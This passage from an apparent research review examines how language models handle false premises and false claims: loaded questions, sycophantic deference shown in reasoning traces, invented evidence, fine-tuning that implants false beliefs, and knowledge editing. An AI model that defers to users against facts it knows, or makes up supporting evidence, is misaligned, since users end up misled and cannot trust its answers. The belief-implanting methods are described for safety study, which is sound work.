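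Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Averaged over the five strengths, the reasoning models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. Some of the improvement came from models disagreeing more readily. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B rejected 67.2% of false claims, up from 54.7%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Reasoning also led models to give fewer neutral replies, and four of the six did worse on claims that were partly true.

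The neutral question works much like the fact question in the three-part test. The models failed to reject 15% to 21% of false claims at this level, and missing knowledge probably explains many of those failures. Between the neutral question and the writing demand, the share of false claims rejected fell by 49 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B, 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for GPT-5 Mini. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, because the claims were the same at every level. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more likely to agree with true claims, so stronger wording made these two models more likely to agree whether or not the claim was true.

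The results for the writing demand are the hardest to interpret. A user who asks for an essay supporting a claim may want a one-sided essay, as for a school debate, but the scoring counts any such essay as a failure if the claim is false. The mild wording doesn't have this problem, since the user only asks for more information. The six models still scored between 5 and 10 points lower with it than with the neutral question.

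An earlier comparison by Kaur and colleagues (2023) used UPHILL, a dataset of 1,945 health claims, including the false claim that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID.

| Model (2023) | Agreed with false claims, neutral question | Agreed with false claims, writing demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 32% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 26% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 60% |
| Bing Copilot | 23% | 28% |

Bing Copilot based its answers on web pages, which may be why the wording affected it so little. But at the strongest level, it still supported 71% of the claims that the researchers had invented, such as one about a liquid-only diet helping with depression. Because these claims were invented, the models had probably never seen anyone debunk them.

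Sathyanathan and colleagues reused the UPHILL claims, which allows a rough comparison over two years. Averaged over the five strengths, the best of the four 2023 models rejected 60% of the false health claims, and the six reasoning models rejected between 61% and 74%. The two studies used different judge models, so small differences between their results mean little.

### Loaded questions about facts the model knows

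These studies report results for whole sets of claims, but Lachenmaier and colleagues compared direct and loaded questions fact by fact. They took German parties' positions from Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice website, and tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model two direct questions about each position, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no". They asked each question three times, so a model that knew the position well would answer correctly all six times. They also asked 882 loaded questions that presupposed the opposite position, again three times each.

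GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 41.4% of its replies and rejected it in 38.1%, and the rest were vague. It did better when it could answer direct questions about the fact, but not reliably. When it had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the assumption in all three replies only 52.7% of the time. When it had answered nearly all of them incorrectly, it accepted the assumption in all three replies 85.4% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the most common result was accepting the assumption in all three replies, even when it had answered every direct question correctly.

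Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate human politeness, since contradicting people can embarrass them. They cite GPT-4o's accuracy on the direct questions, which was 89.5% when the answer was "yes" but only 63.6% when it was "no". This is fairly weak evidence for politeness, because a model that leans towards "yes" whenever it is unsure would produce the same gap. The study also didn't analyse replies to loaded questions with true assumptions, so it doesn't show how often the models wrongly reject such assumptions.

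In their companion study, Sieker and colleagues tested much less plausible assumptions, such as a left-wing politician performing a magic show at the AfD's party conference. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these and Mistral-7B rejected 2%. GPT-4o's result may just reflect higher confidence about the relevant facts, but it also resembles the Moses illusion. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often fail to notice that it should be Noah, but they do notice the error when the name is Nixon.

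EchoMist shows a similar gap between direct and loaded questions. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 81.8% of multiple-choice questions about whether claims were true, but it reinforced false claims in 57% of its replies to questions that assumed them. OpenAI's o1, the best of 15 models, did so in 25.8%. Guo and colleagues did not match these results claim by claim, so we can't tell how often a model reinforced a claim it knew was false. In three smaller models, the researchers also found that the models handled loaded questions worse when the models were less certain about the assumed claim. A careful person would be more likely to question an assumption they were unsure of.

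### When the false premise takes several facts to find

The AfD question contains a single false statement that a model can look up. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) has 700 questions whose false assumption usually appears only after a model combines two or more facts. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati first carried it at Rio in 2016. Iran's freestyle gold there went to Hassan Yazdani at 74 kg, so the wrestler in the question doesn't exist. A model can't notice this without working out which Olympics the question means.

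Each question came with three plausible answers and "I do not know", which was the only correct choice. If a model chose it, the researchers asked whether it lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information. They tested six models in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the first task, choosing "I do not know" for 46% of the questions, compared with 29% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 23% for GPT-4o. Gemini did best on the follow-up question, with 26%. The follow-up scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o's was 25%, higher than its score on the first task, which is impossible if both are shares of all 700 questions.

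MultiHoax does not test whether models know each fact separately, so their low scores could reflect missing knowledge, a failure to combine the facts or a failure to check the question's assumptions. The main scores also don't include matching questions without false assumptions, so they don't measure how often models wrongly object to a sound question. They also predate models such as GPT-6 Astra, which are much better at combining facts.

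### Did the model fail to check, or did it defer?

Two explanations could account for most of these results. The model may never check the assumption, because the question directs its attention elsewhere. Or it may check, detect the conflict, and go along with the user anyway. Researchers call this second tendency sycophancy, which means siding with what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. A reminder to check should help in the first case, but in the second the model has already checked and would have to disagree more readily.

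One way to tell whether a model failed to check an assumption or deferred to the user is to read its reasoning trace. If the model didn't check, the relevant fact should be absent. If it deferred, the fact should appear and the model should then abandon it without a good reason. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models on images, counts a trace as sycophantic if, for example, the model reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's wrong one without citing anything new in the picture.

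*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes a user who mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model first reasons towards the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it brings up the village and turns towards the user's answer. To find such turning points, the researchers delete a sentence from the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the right answer becomes sufficiently more likely, the deleted sentence had committed the model to the wrong one. This is good evidence that models defer to users, but this user openly proposed an answer, and a presupposition puts less pressure on the model.

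The trace evidence is more mixed for presuppositions. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 traces in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B ended up supporting a false claim. In 57%, the model expressed some uncertainty. In most of those, it then made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim and built on them in later steps. In 43% of all the traces, the model left out or misrepresented facts that counted against the claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report.

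Sathyanathan and colleagues think sycophancy is part of the cause. They add that developers train reasoning models to settle on one final answer, which may make the models less likely to correct a mistake. The selective use of evidence fits sycophancy best, but only where the trace shows that the model had recalled the contrary fact. Otherwise, the model may never have recalled it. The errors made while gathering support look more like a poor check, in which the model searched for evidence for the claim but not against it. The researchers read only failures, so it is unknown how often models express the same doubts and then correct the claim.

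In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding details to a request makes models stop correcting its false premise. They wrote 300 requests with false premises, such as one to summarize the speech Einstein gave on winning the Nobel Prize for relativity. (He won it for the photoelectric effect.) Between January and March 2026, they gave eight models each request, first on its own and then with details about the user, the format and what to leave out. The models corrected 80% to 99% of the premises when the requests had no added details. When the details were added, the models went along with 19% to 90% of the premises they had previously corrected.

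| Model | Corrected when alone | Went along with in context, of those corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

The last column overstates how often a single request would mislead a model. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each request and counted a premise as accepted if the model accepted it in any of them. In a separate experiment that combined all the additions, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of the premises.

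That experiment also added the details one at a time, and the results don't fit simple deference very well. Describing the user, for example as a graduate student with a deadline, raised acceptance by only 0.4 points on average across six models. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and an instruction such as "without any extra explanations" by 10.1. A lack of room for corrections doesn't seem to explain the effect of the length limit, because Gemini 3 Flash accepted 39.5% of false premises with a limit of 3,000 words, 29.3% with a limit of 50, and 14.7% with no limit. The limit seems to have made the model treat the request as a writing task to complete.

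Stronger pressure could even make a model accept fewer premises. When a prompt told GPT-5.1 to state the claim as fact without caveats, the model accepted 90.0% of the premises. When the prompt told it to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise, acceptance fell to 38.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the blunter wording triggered the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

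Chen and colleagues conclude from measurements inside Qwen3.5-9B that the model notices the error but fails to mention it. The model gave the false words similarly low probabilities whether or not it went on to correct them. However, an unusual name can also have a low probability in a true sentence, and they didn't measure true versions of the premises for comparison. Another of their results is evidence against their conclusion. When the model went along with a premise, its early layers had given the false claim only about 60% as much attention as when it corrected the premise, which would be expected if the added instructions had drawn attention away before a check could start.

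Agreement can also come from trust in a source rather than a tendency to please the user. The middle levels of the five-strength scale mention studies or credible sources, so they may test both at once. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) separated the two by attributing the same wrong trivia answer to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, attribution to the source changed between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct. Neither version affected the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

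Kumar and Chopra then found the pattern of internal activity associated with each kind of endorsement and removed it from the model. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. A model that has learned not to agree with users when they are wrong may therefore still agree with a false claim that comes with a citation.

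Both explanations are probably right for some cases. The tectonic-plate trace shows a model giving up a correct answer for the user's sake, much as GLM-5.1 often pointed out a trap in SaliTrap and did the task anyway. In Chen and colleagues' requests, instructions about the output had more effect than information about the user, which suggests that distraction, or a narrow reading of the task, matters more there. A more direct test would keep the request the same and change only who holds the false belief. Models are deferring if they accept a false claim from the user but correct it when a stranger holds it, and they are probably not checking the claim if they miss it equally often in both cases.

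### When a model should go along

Going along with a false premise is often the right response. Someone who asks why Dracula has no reflection doesn't need to hear that vampires aren't real, and a student who asks how the First World War would have gone if the Somme had been a quick victory doesn't need a reminder that it wasn't. A historian who asks why doctors once believed that bleeding cured fevers is assuming only that doctors believed it, which is true. All three questions can be answered correctly because nobody is presenting the false claim as a fact.

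A model should correct a false claim when the user believes it and the answer would mislead them or someone else. A parent who asks how far to live from a 5G mast might move house because of the answer. Several of Chen and colleagues' prompts say that the text will go straight into a paper, where readers would take it as fact. Even if the user wants no extra comments, the model can correct the claim in the text itself by writing that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect. A request for a report "confirming" that the Sphinx is east of the Nile is less clear, because the user may be mistaken or may want an exercise in persuasion. One sentence saying that the Sphinx is west of the Nile would serve either user.

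Models can also correct users too often. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in only about 13%. Among the detection methods they compared, those that caught more false presuppositions usually also rejected more true ones. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the most true presuppositions in a setting with web search, where it accepted 76.3% of them and rejected 93.7% of the false ones. At those rates, if every question had one presupposition and 13% were false, the model would make about 12 correct objections and 21 mistaken ones per 100 questions. On questions about cancer, it accepted at most a third of the true presuppositions.

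Models can also refuse too rarely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small model, built to run on the user's device, that wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 sound questions but made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise. Comparable Gemma and Llama models made up answers 43 and 56 percentage points less often.

Wang and colleagues rank the methods by a score that weights each kind of question by how common it is, and answering without any special check ranks best. That ranking treats needless and missed corrections as equally bad, but the right balance between them depends on the kind of false assumption. To build EchoMist, Guo and colleagues searched the same collection of conversations and estimated that only about one in 500 involved misinformation that was both widespread and potentially harmful. Missing one of those could do far more damage than making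 an unnecessary correction about something trivial.

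## False claims absorbed during training

When a user assumes that France has a king, the model can object in its reply, but it can't object to a false claim in a training document because it doesn't write a reply when it is trained on one.

### What the loss measures

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is a sum over the tokens of the document:

loss = −Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

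Each term in the training loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so nothing in the loss compares the document with what it implies or with anything else the model can state.

Suppose a document says that the gold medal in the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics went to Ed Sheeran. A model that knows Noah Lyles won might give "Ed" a probability *p* of 0.0001, for a loss of −ln 0.0001, or about 9.2. If *p* were 0.9, the loss would be only 0.1. Training also pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, which is nearly 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Training therefore treats the model's knowledge of the real winner only as a prediction error, and that knowledge makes the push towards "Ed" stronger.

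Adding "the following story is false" at the top of a document gives the model more text to predict. The model could learn that documents with this warning say Sheeran won, which would do no harm, or it could learn that Sheeran actually won. Either lesson makes the story easier to predict, so the loss on these documents does little to favour the harmless one.

### Documents marked as false

*Negation Neglect* (May 2026) tested this with the Sheeran story and five other false claims. Before fine-tuning, the models knew that Sheeran had not won. The researchers then fine-tuned them on documents that presented the claims as fact but carried warnings that they were false, and measured how often the models answered as if the claims were true.

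| What the models had seen | Belief in the six claims |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 2.5% |
| The documents in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |
| Training documents with corrections | 39.9% |
| Training documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. The models could understand the warnings, since belief stayed low when they read the documents in a prompt. Corrections worked better but still left belief at about sixteen times its starting level.

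Models mostly learned the negation when it was part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". This fits how the loss is calculated, because a model that had learned "Sheeran won" would predict "did not" badly. A separate warning leaves the false sentence intact, so the model still has to predict every word of it. The paper's own explanation is that fine-tuning favours solutions in which the claim is true. A network can learn to keep the claim and the warning together, but further training tends to undo this.

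*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found much the same for plausible claims. The researchers began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even when it listed which details were false. When asked directly, the models easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy. The reduction for absurd claims fits less well with *Negation Neglect*, which used the implausible claim that a singer had won an Olympic sprint. The two studies used different claims and questions, which may explain the difference.

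In one variation, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats that opened with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. When they tested the model without that instruction, it did not believe the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-played but not how it ordinarily answered. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document instead of a chat did not fully prevent belief.

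### What should have given Sheeran away

Several well-known facts count against the Sheeran story. His age is the weakest evidence. He was born in February 1991, so he was 33 at the time of the race, but Linford Christie won the Olympic 100 metres at 32. His profession is better evidence, because he was two years into a world tour and had no athletics career. The sprint times are stronger still. Lyles won in 9.79 seconds, and the entry standard was 10.00. Anyone that fast would have years of race results, and Sheeran has none. The shortest check needs no arithmetic, since Lyles won and the race had one winner.

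The belief rates don't show what happened to these facts during training. A trained model may still know that Lyles won but not connect this with Sheeran's supposed victory, leaving the knowledge unused. Or it may have rearranged the results and now place Lyles second. A direct test would be to ask the trained model for the entry standard, then whether a singer with no recorded races could have met it, and only then who won.

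In the closest existing experiment, Slocum and colleagues found outside facts that conflicted with each implanted claim and presented the conflict to the trained models. The models generally kept the claim, often answering that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". The experiment tests the last two of the five steps, because the researchers had already noticed the problem and supplied the relevant fact. It doesn't show whether the models would have found the conflict themselves.

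### How far an implanted claim spreads

Slocum and colleagues studied synthetic document fine-tuning, a method for making a model believe a claim that researchers choose. Safety researchers use it to see how a model behaves when it holds a particular belief. For each false claim, another model first describes a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasoning and consequences. It then writes about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, averaging 500 tokens each. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

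Researchers implanted 24 claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. The claims fell into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Officials abandoned the US tariffs of April 2025 within days | Nothing in the original training data |
| Before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
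| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

To test whether a false claim affected a model's other answers, the researchers asked questions that never mentioned it. They taught one model that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation built from several guesses). For example, a bakery's budget for equipment repairs depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The trained models used their false beliefs in all three kinds of task, but they used egregious ones less reliably in the practical tasks. The inverse-cube law even affected estimates of the chance of finding planets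 around other stars.

So the models can carry a false claim through several steps of reasoning, but they may not be working out its consequences from scratch, because the documents already describe many of them. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Varied documents also explain away some of the conflicts with known facts that a model might find if it checked the claim. For example, they may explain how the year could stay the same length under a new law of gravity.

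### Holding out under questioning

Models continued to believe most implanted claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that recent training had taught them something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly. Models that had received the claim only in a prompt abandoned it far more often.

Extra reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, and told it to consider whether its beliefs contradicted other known facts. Varying the length of its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one trace about cakes, it recalled that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the false figure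 of 450°F. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, believed the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, but the study predates the strongest models of 2026.

In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns, but its arguments could be weak. In one published example, a model trained on the Kansas story wrote that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48% and had triggered a six-week abortion ban. The opponent replied that the margin was too narrow for such a sweeping change, but a majority is enough to pass an amendment. A stronger objection would have been that Kansas clinics went on treating patients from neighbouring states with bans, and a model's resistance to the weak argument is little evidence of how it would respond to a strong one.

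When questioned, models more readily rejected claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers showed it a text containing the law and asked what was false. It had kept enough correct physics to reject the law but did not use that physics while calculating. The question implied that the text contained an error, but that hint alone was not enough for more plausible claims. When asked what was false in the Kansas story, the model raised a minor objection to the six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

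The law of gravity also shows how little work a real check would take. Under an inverse-cube law, a planet in a circular orbit has *v*²/*r* proportional to 1/*r*³, so its speed is proportional to 1/*r* and the time for one orbit, 2π*r*/*v*, is proportional to *r*². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2², or about 27 Earth years, but it lasts 11.9. A model that knows Jupiter's distance and the length of its year can refute the law with one multiplication, but only if something prompts it to try.

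The more firmly a model had rejected a claim beforehand, the harder it was to train the model to believe it. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training, and this predicted the success of the training fairly well (*r*² near 0.6 on most measures). Absurd claims also needed more documents. Prior knowledge therefore makes false claims harder to train in, but it is not a check, because enough repetition can overcome it without anyone addressing why the claim seemed false. People also find repeated statements more believable, even when they know better. The belief rates exclude replies that the judge model could not classify as belief or disbelief, so a model that hedged in half its answers could still score 100%.

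### Who is making the claim

The apparent source of a claim in a prompt strongly affects whether models accept it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed the same wrong answer to sources with different stated records of accuracy, and models followed it more often as the record improved. They were especially likely to accept a claim presented as the official result of a lookup tool.

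Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents to attribute the false claims to famous people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and the change made almost no difference to how much the models believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on a few tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. Repeating the claim clearly and making the documents agree with each other had much larger effects. Some earlier research suggested that models learn more from reliable-looking texts, so the finding about sources may depend on the setting.

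### False facts supplied in the prompt

A model usually treats a claim in its prompt as something it has been told, without coming to believe it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a model believe such claims. Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a separate training run for every claim, so they trained a single model to believe any statement placed in a labelled slot in its prompt. Each training document followed a slot containing a claim and was written as if that claim were true.

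A reply counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt in either its answer or its reasoning trace. By this measure, the original Qwen3-8B believed new false facts 9% of the time on simple questions. It often acted on them but nearly always cited the prompt. Training on 100 facts raised the rate on facts it had never seen to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of unseen facts after training but kept citing the prompt, so its belief rate stayed at or below 20%.

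Some replies show obvious failures to check dates. After training on the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, Qwen3-8B calculated the company's age by subtracting 1995 from 2023 and answered 28 years. OLMo-2-7B, after the same kind of training, defended the 1995 date when a user pointed out that Apple's own history dates the company to 1976. It said Apple's logo had helped cause the confusion. In the same paragraph, it said a designer had drawn the logo in 1977, but it did not compare that year with the founding date it was defending, which was eighteen years later.

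A model can also change a true fact to fit a false claim. When the slot contained the false claim that Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in 1978, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that they had created their BASIC program for the Altair computer that year, though they actually wrote it in 1975. The altered date makes the story more consistent and removes a fact that could have exposed the error. These replies come from a sample of successful cases, so they illustrate such failures but do not show how common they are.

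Sutradhar and Roger also examined Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into the words it points towards. They counted how many of the ten strongest words were ones such as "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false statement in the slot and 0.007 just after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010. The original model had therefore detected an error before it wrote anything, while the trained model showed no sign of doing so.

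That could mean the trained model took the statement to be true, or that training had made it react less to falsehoods in general. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When false statements appeared in the prompt outside the slot, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. The trained model's beliefs were also weaker than those produced by a separate training run for each fact. It maintained a false fact through two user rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

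Training a model on one falsehood can make it more likely to believe others. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained on a single false fact, whether invented things such as a mineral called orrenite were real. On average, the models gave "real" a probability of 34.3%, compared with 0.8% for the original model. The one model trained on many facts gave 11.6%. The models remained about as confident as before that genuine minerals, rivers and companies were real, but they had become worse at recognizing invented ones.

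### New facts that stay where they are put

The opposite failure is when a model learns a new claim that is true, or that the developer wants it to accept, but doesn't change the answers that depend on it. Researchers usually study this with knowledge editing, which replaces one fact by changing a few of the network's weights, without a full round of training.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called the changes that should follow an edit its ripple effects, and built a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure them. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then tests six things:

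| Test | After the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Facts about the new brother | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
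| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues used only edits that had worked and test questions whose original answers the model knew, so a method could not fail simply because the model lacked those facts. Three editing methods still averaged only 38% to 66% across the six tests on models from 2019 to 2023. Scores for logical generalization were especially uneven. With a method called ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% on randomly chosen people and things but 5.5% on popular ones, about which it knew more facts that needed changing.

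Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the network, by an average of 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. When editing failed, it had usually disturbed the connected facts without updating them. With ROME on LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in 20.5% of the failures examined. In 45%, it said the answer was unknown or gave a similar response, and in the rest it named something wrong or produced unrelated text.

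Some of these edits would themselves fail an implication check. Cohen and colleagues created false facts by replacing a person or place with another of the same type. In one edit, Bill Gates, who was born in 1955, is married to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died in 1553. The benchmark rewards a model for accepting the marriage and adjusting related facts, while a careful reader would reject the marriage. A conflict between two claims doesn't determine which one to reject, but knowledge editing assumes in advance that the new one should be kept.

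### Teaching an edit to spread

Ordinary training on a sentence has the same weakness as editing. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on new facts and tested it on RippleEdits questions. Training the whole network raised accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions whose answer appeared in the new sentence, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest. The model had learned to repeat the sentence but not to use it to answer other questions. Balesni and colleagues found the same problem with invented facts.

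PropMEND adds a second network that changes how the first one learns. The training program works out the usual correction for a new sentence, such as one saying that Keir Starmer has become prime minister. The second network modifies that correction before it takes effect. During its own training, its score depends on how well the corrected model answers *P* questions about consequences, such as the year of the prime minister's birth:

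loss = −(1/*P*) Σ log *p*(answer | question), measured after the correction

This puts the consequences in the loss, which ordinary training does not do. On questions whose answers were not in the new sentence, accuracy rose from 9.2% to 22.4%, while the next best editing method reached 12.7%. Putting the sentence in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Some of the remaining errors come from missing knowledge, because many questions are about obscure people whom such a small model doesn't know. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues wrote a second test about invented people with ties to well-known countries. PropMEND answered 64.0% of these questions correctly when it had been trained on the same kinds of facts and people, but only 17.7% in the hardest setting, where both were new. It had learned to pass on the kinds of consequences it was trained on much better than consequences in general.

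Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, take the more direct approach of writing out an edit's consequences. Their program collects rules from Wikidata, a large public database, and prompts a language model to identify those that hold generally. One rule is that a child's mother is the spouse of the child's father. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets Mary, and also edits in the fact that Alice's mother is Mary.

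With this addition, the editing method MEMIT rose from 18.6% to 58.7% on logical generalization in Llama-3-8B. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, although an improved version of MEMIT avoided nearly all of this loss. Dong and colleagues chose rules for the relations that RippleEdits tests, so the gain probably overstates how much the method would help with other kinds of facts. The program also did the derivation, so the edited model hasn't learned to derive anything itself.

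Some rules don't determine which fact should change. If Alice and Carol turn out to be siblings, Alice's father may need to change to match Carol's, or the other way round. ChainEdit can list both possibilities but leaves the choice to the user or another program. It also doesn't check whether the original edit was correct, although it has most of what an implication check needs. It derives that Alice's mother should be Mary, and it could query the model about who Alice's mother is before changing anything. A different answer would be a reason to doubt the new claim, but ChainEdit overwrites that answer.

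## Prompts that tell a model to check

ChainEdit uses a separate program to work out what an edit implies. Asking the model to do this itself takes less work. Researchers have proposed many prompts for this since 2022, and four of the main procedures can be compared on the same false claim, that a grandfather born in 1931 fought at the Somme.

### Four procedures for one false story

The simplest procedure has the model recall relevant facts first:

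1. Ask the model to list facts that bear on the request.
2. Ask it to write the tribute with the list in view.

If the list includes the date of the battle, 1916 and 1931 appear close together and the model only has to compare them. But the prompt doesn't define what makes a fact relevant, so the model could list accurate facts that don't help, such as the casualty figures and the first use of tanks.

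Listing preconditions gives the search a direction:

1. Ask the model what must be true if the story is true.
2. Ask it to check each item.
3. Ask it to write the tribute only if every item holds.

Here the list should include that the man was alive during the battle and that he was old enough to fight. The age requirement leads the model to the date and the subtraction. Some versions of the prompt leave out the explicit check and ask only for the list and then an answer.

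*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a longer procedure, in which the same model does all the work:

1. Write a draft. The tribute puts the grandfather in the trenches.
2. Read the request and the draft, and write questions that could expose mistakes, such as "When was the Battle of the Somme?" and "How old was a man born in 1931 at that time?"
3. Answer the questions and compare the answers with the draft.
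4. Revise the draft to remove any conflicts.

The third step has several versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers them in one go. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. Separation should help because a model tends to stay consistent with the text already in its context, so a draft full of trenches makes its answers more likely to agree with the story. The procedure still depends on asking questions that expose the conflict.

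Backward self-verification comes from arithmetic. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) used it to choose between several answers to the same problem:

1. Solve the problem several times and collect the different answers.
2. Take one answer as given and hide a number from the original problem.
3. Ask the model to work out the hidden number, and repeat this several times.
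4. Do the same for the other answers, and choose the one that most often recovers the original number.

For the story, the tester would assume that the man fought at the Somme and hide his birth year. A model should then put his birth in the 1880s or 1890s, which conflicts with the stated year, 1931. For questions without suitable numbers, the tester asks the model whether all the conditions can be true together, much like the conflict question in the three-part test. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) hides each number in turn, so nobody has to guess which one matters, and combines the result with ordinary forward solving.

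Both backward methods rely on the original problem being sound, so a mismatch counts as evidence against the answer. If the story is false, the user would have to treat the mismatch as evidence against the story instead.

| Procedure | Steps it supplies | Steps it leaves to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall facts first | Recall | Derive, compare, act |
| List preconditions, then check them | Derive, compare, act | Recall |
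| Chain-of-Verification | Derive, recall, compare, act | None, if the questions are good |
| Backward self-verification | Derive, compare | Recall, act |

None of them supplies the first step, noticing that a check is called for. Whoever runs the procedure has already taken that step.

### Self-correction since 2023

These procedures work only if a model can find its own mistakes, and early evidence on that was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves and sometimes did worse after the review. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that performance fell on every benchmark in the 2023 study. It also describes research in which the best models of the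 time could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

Pressing a model to reconsider can also make it less accurate, as *Are You Sure?* (2023) found when users challenged models' answers. A model that changes its answer whenever someone doubts it will replace some correct answers with wrong ones, even though it also fixes some mistakes.

This is consistent with the reported success of Chain-of-Verification. A model can recall the date of a battle in a separate prompt, but to find a mistake in a long argument it has to follow the argument again, and it may make the same mistake.

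*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that models can correct their own answers. Huang and colleagues also published their results before reasoning models became common. A reasoning trace lets a model check a claim before answering, so the earlier finding doesn't establish a limit on current models, although reasoning brought only modest gains on loaded questions.

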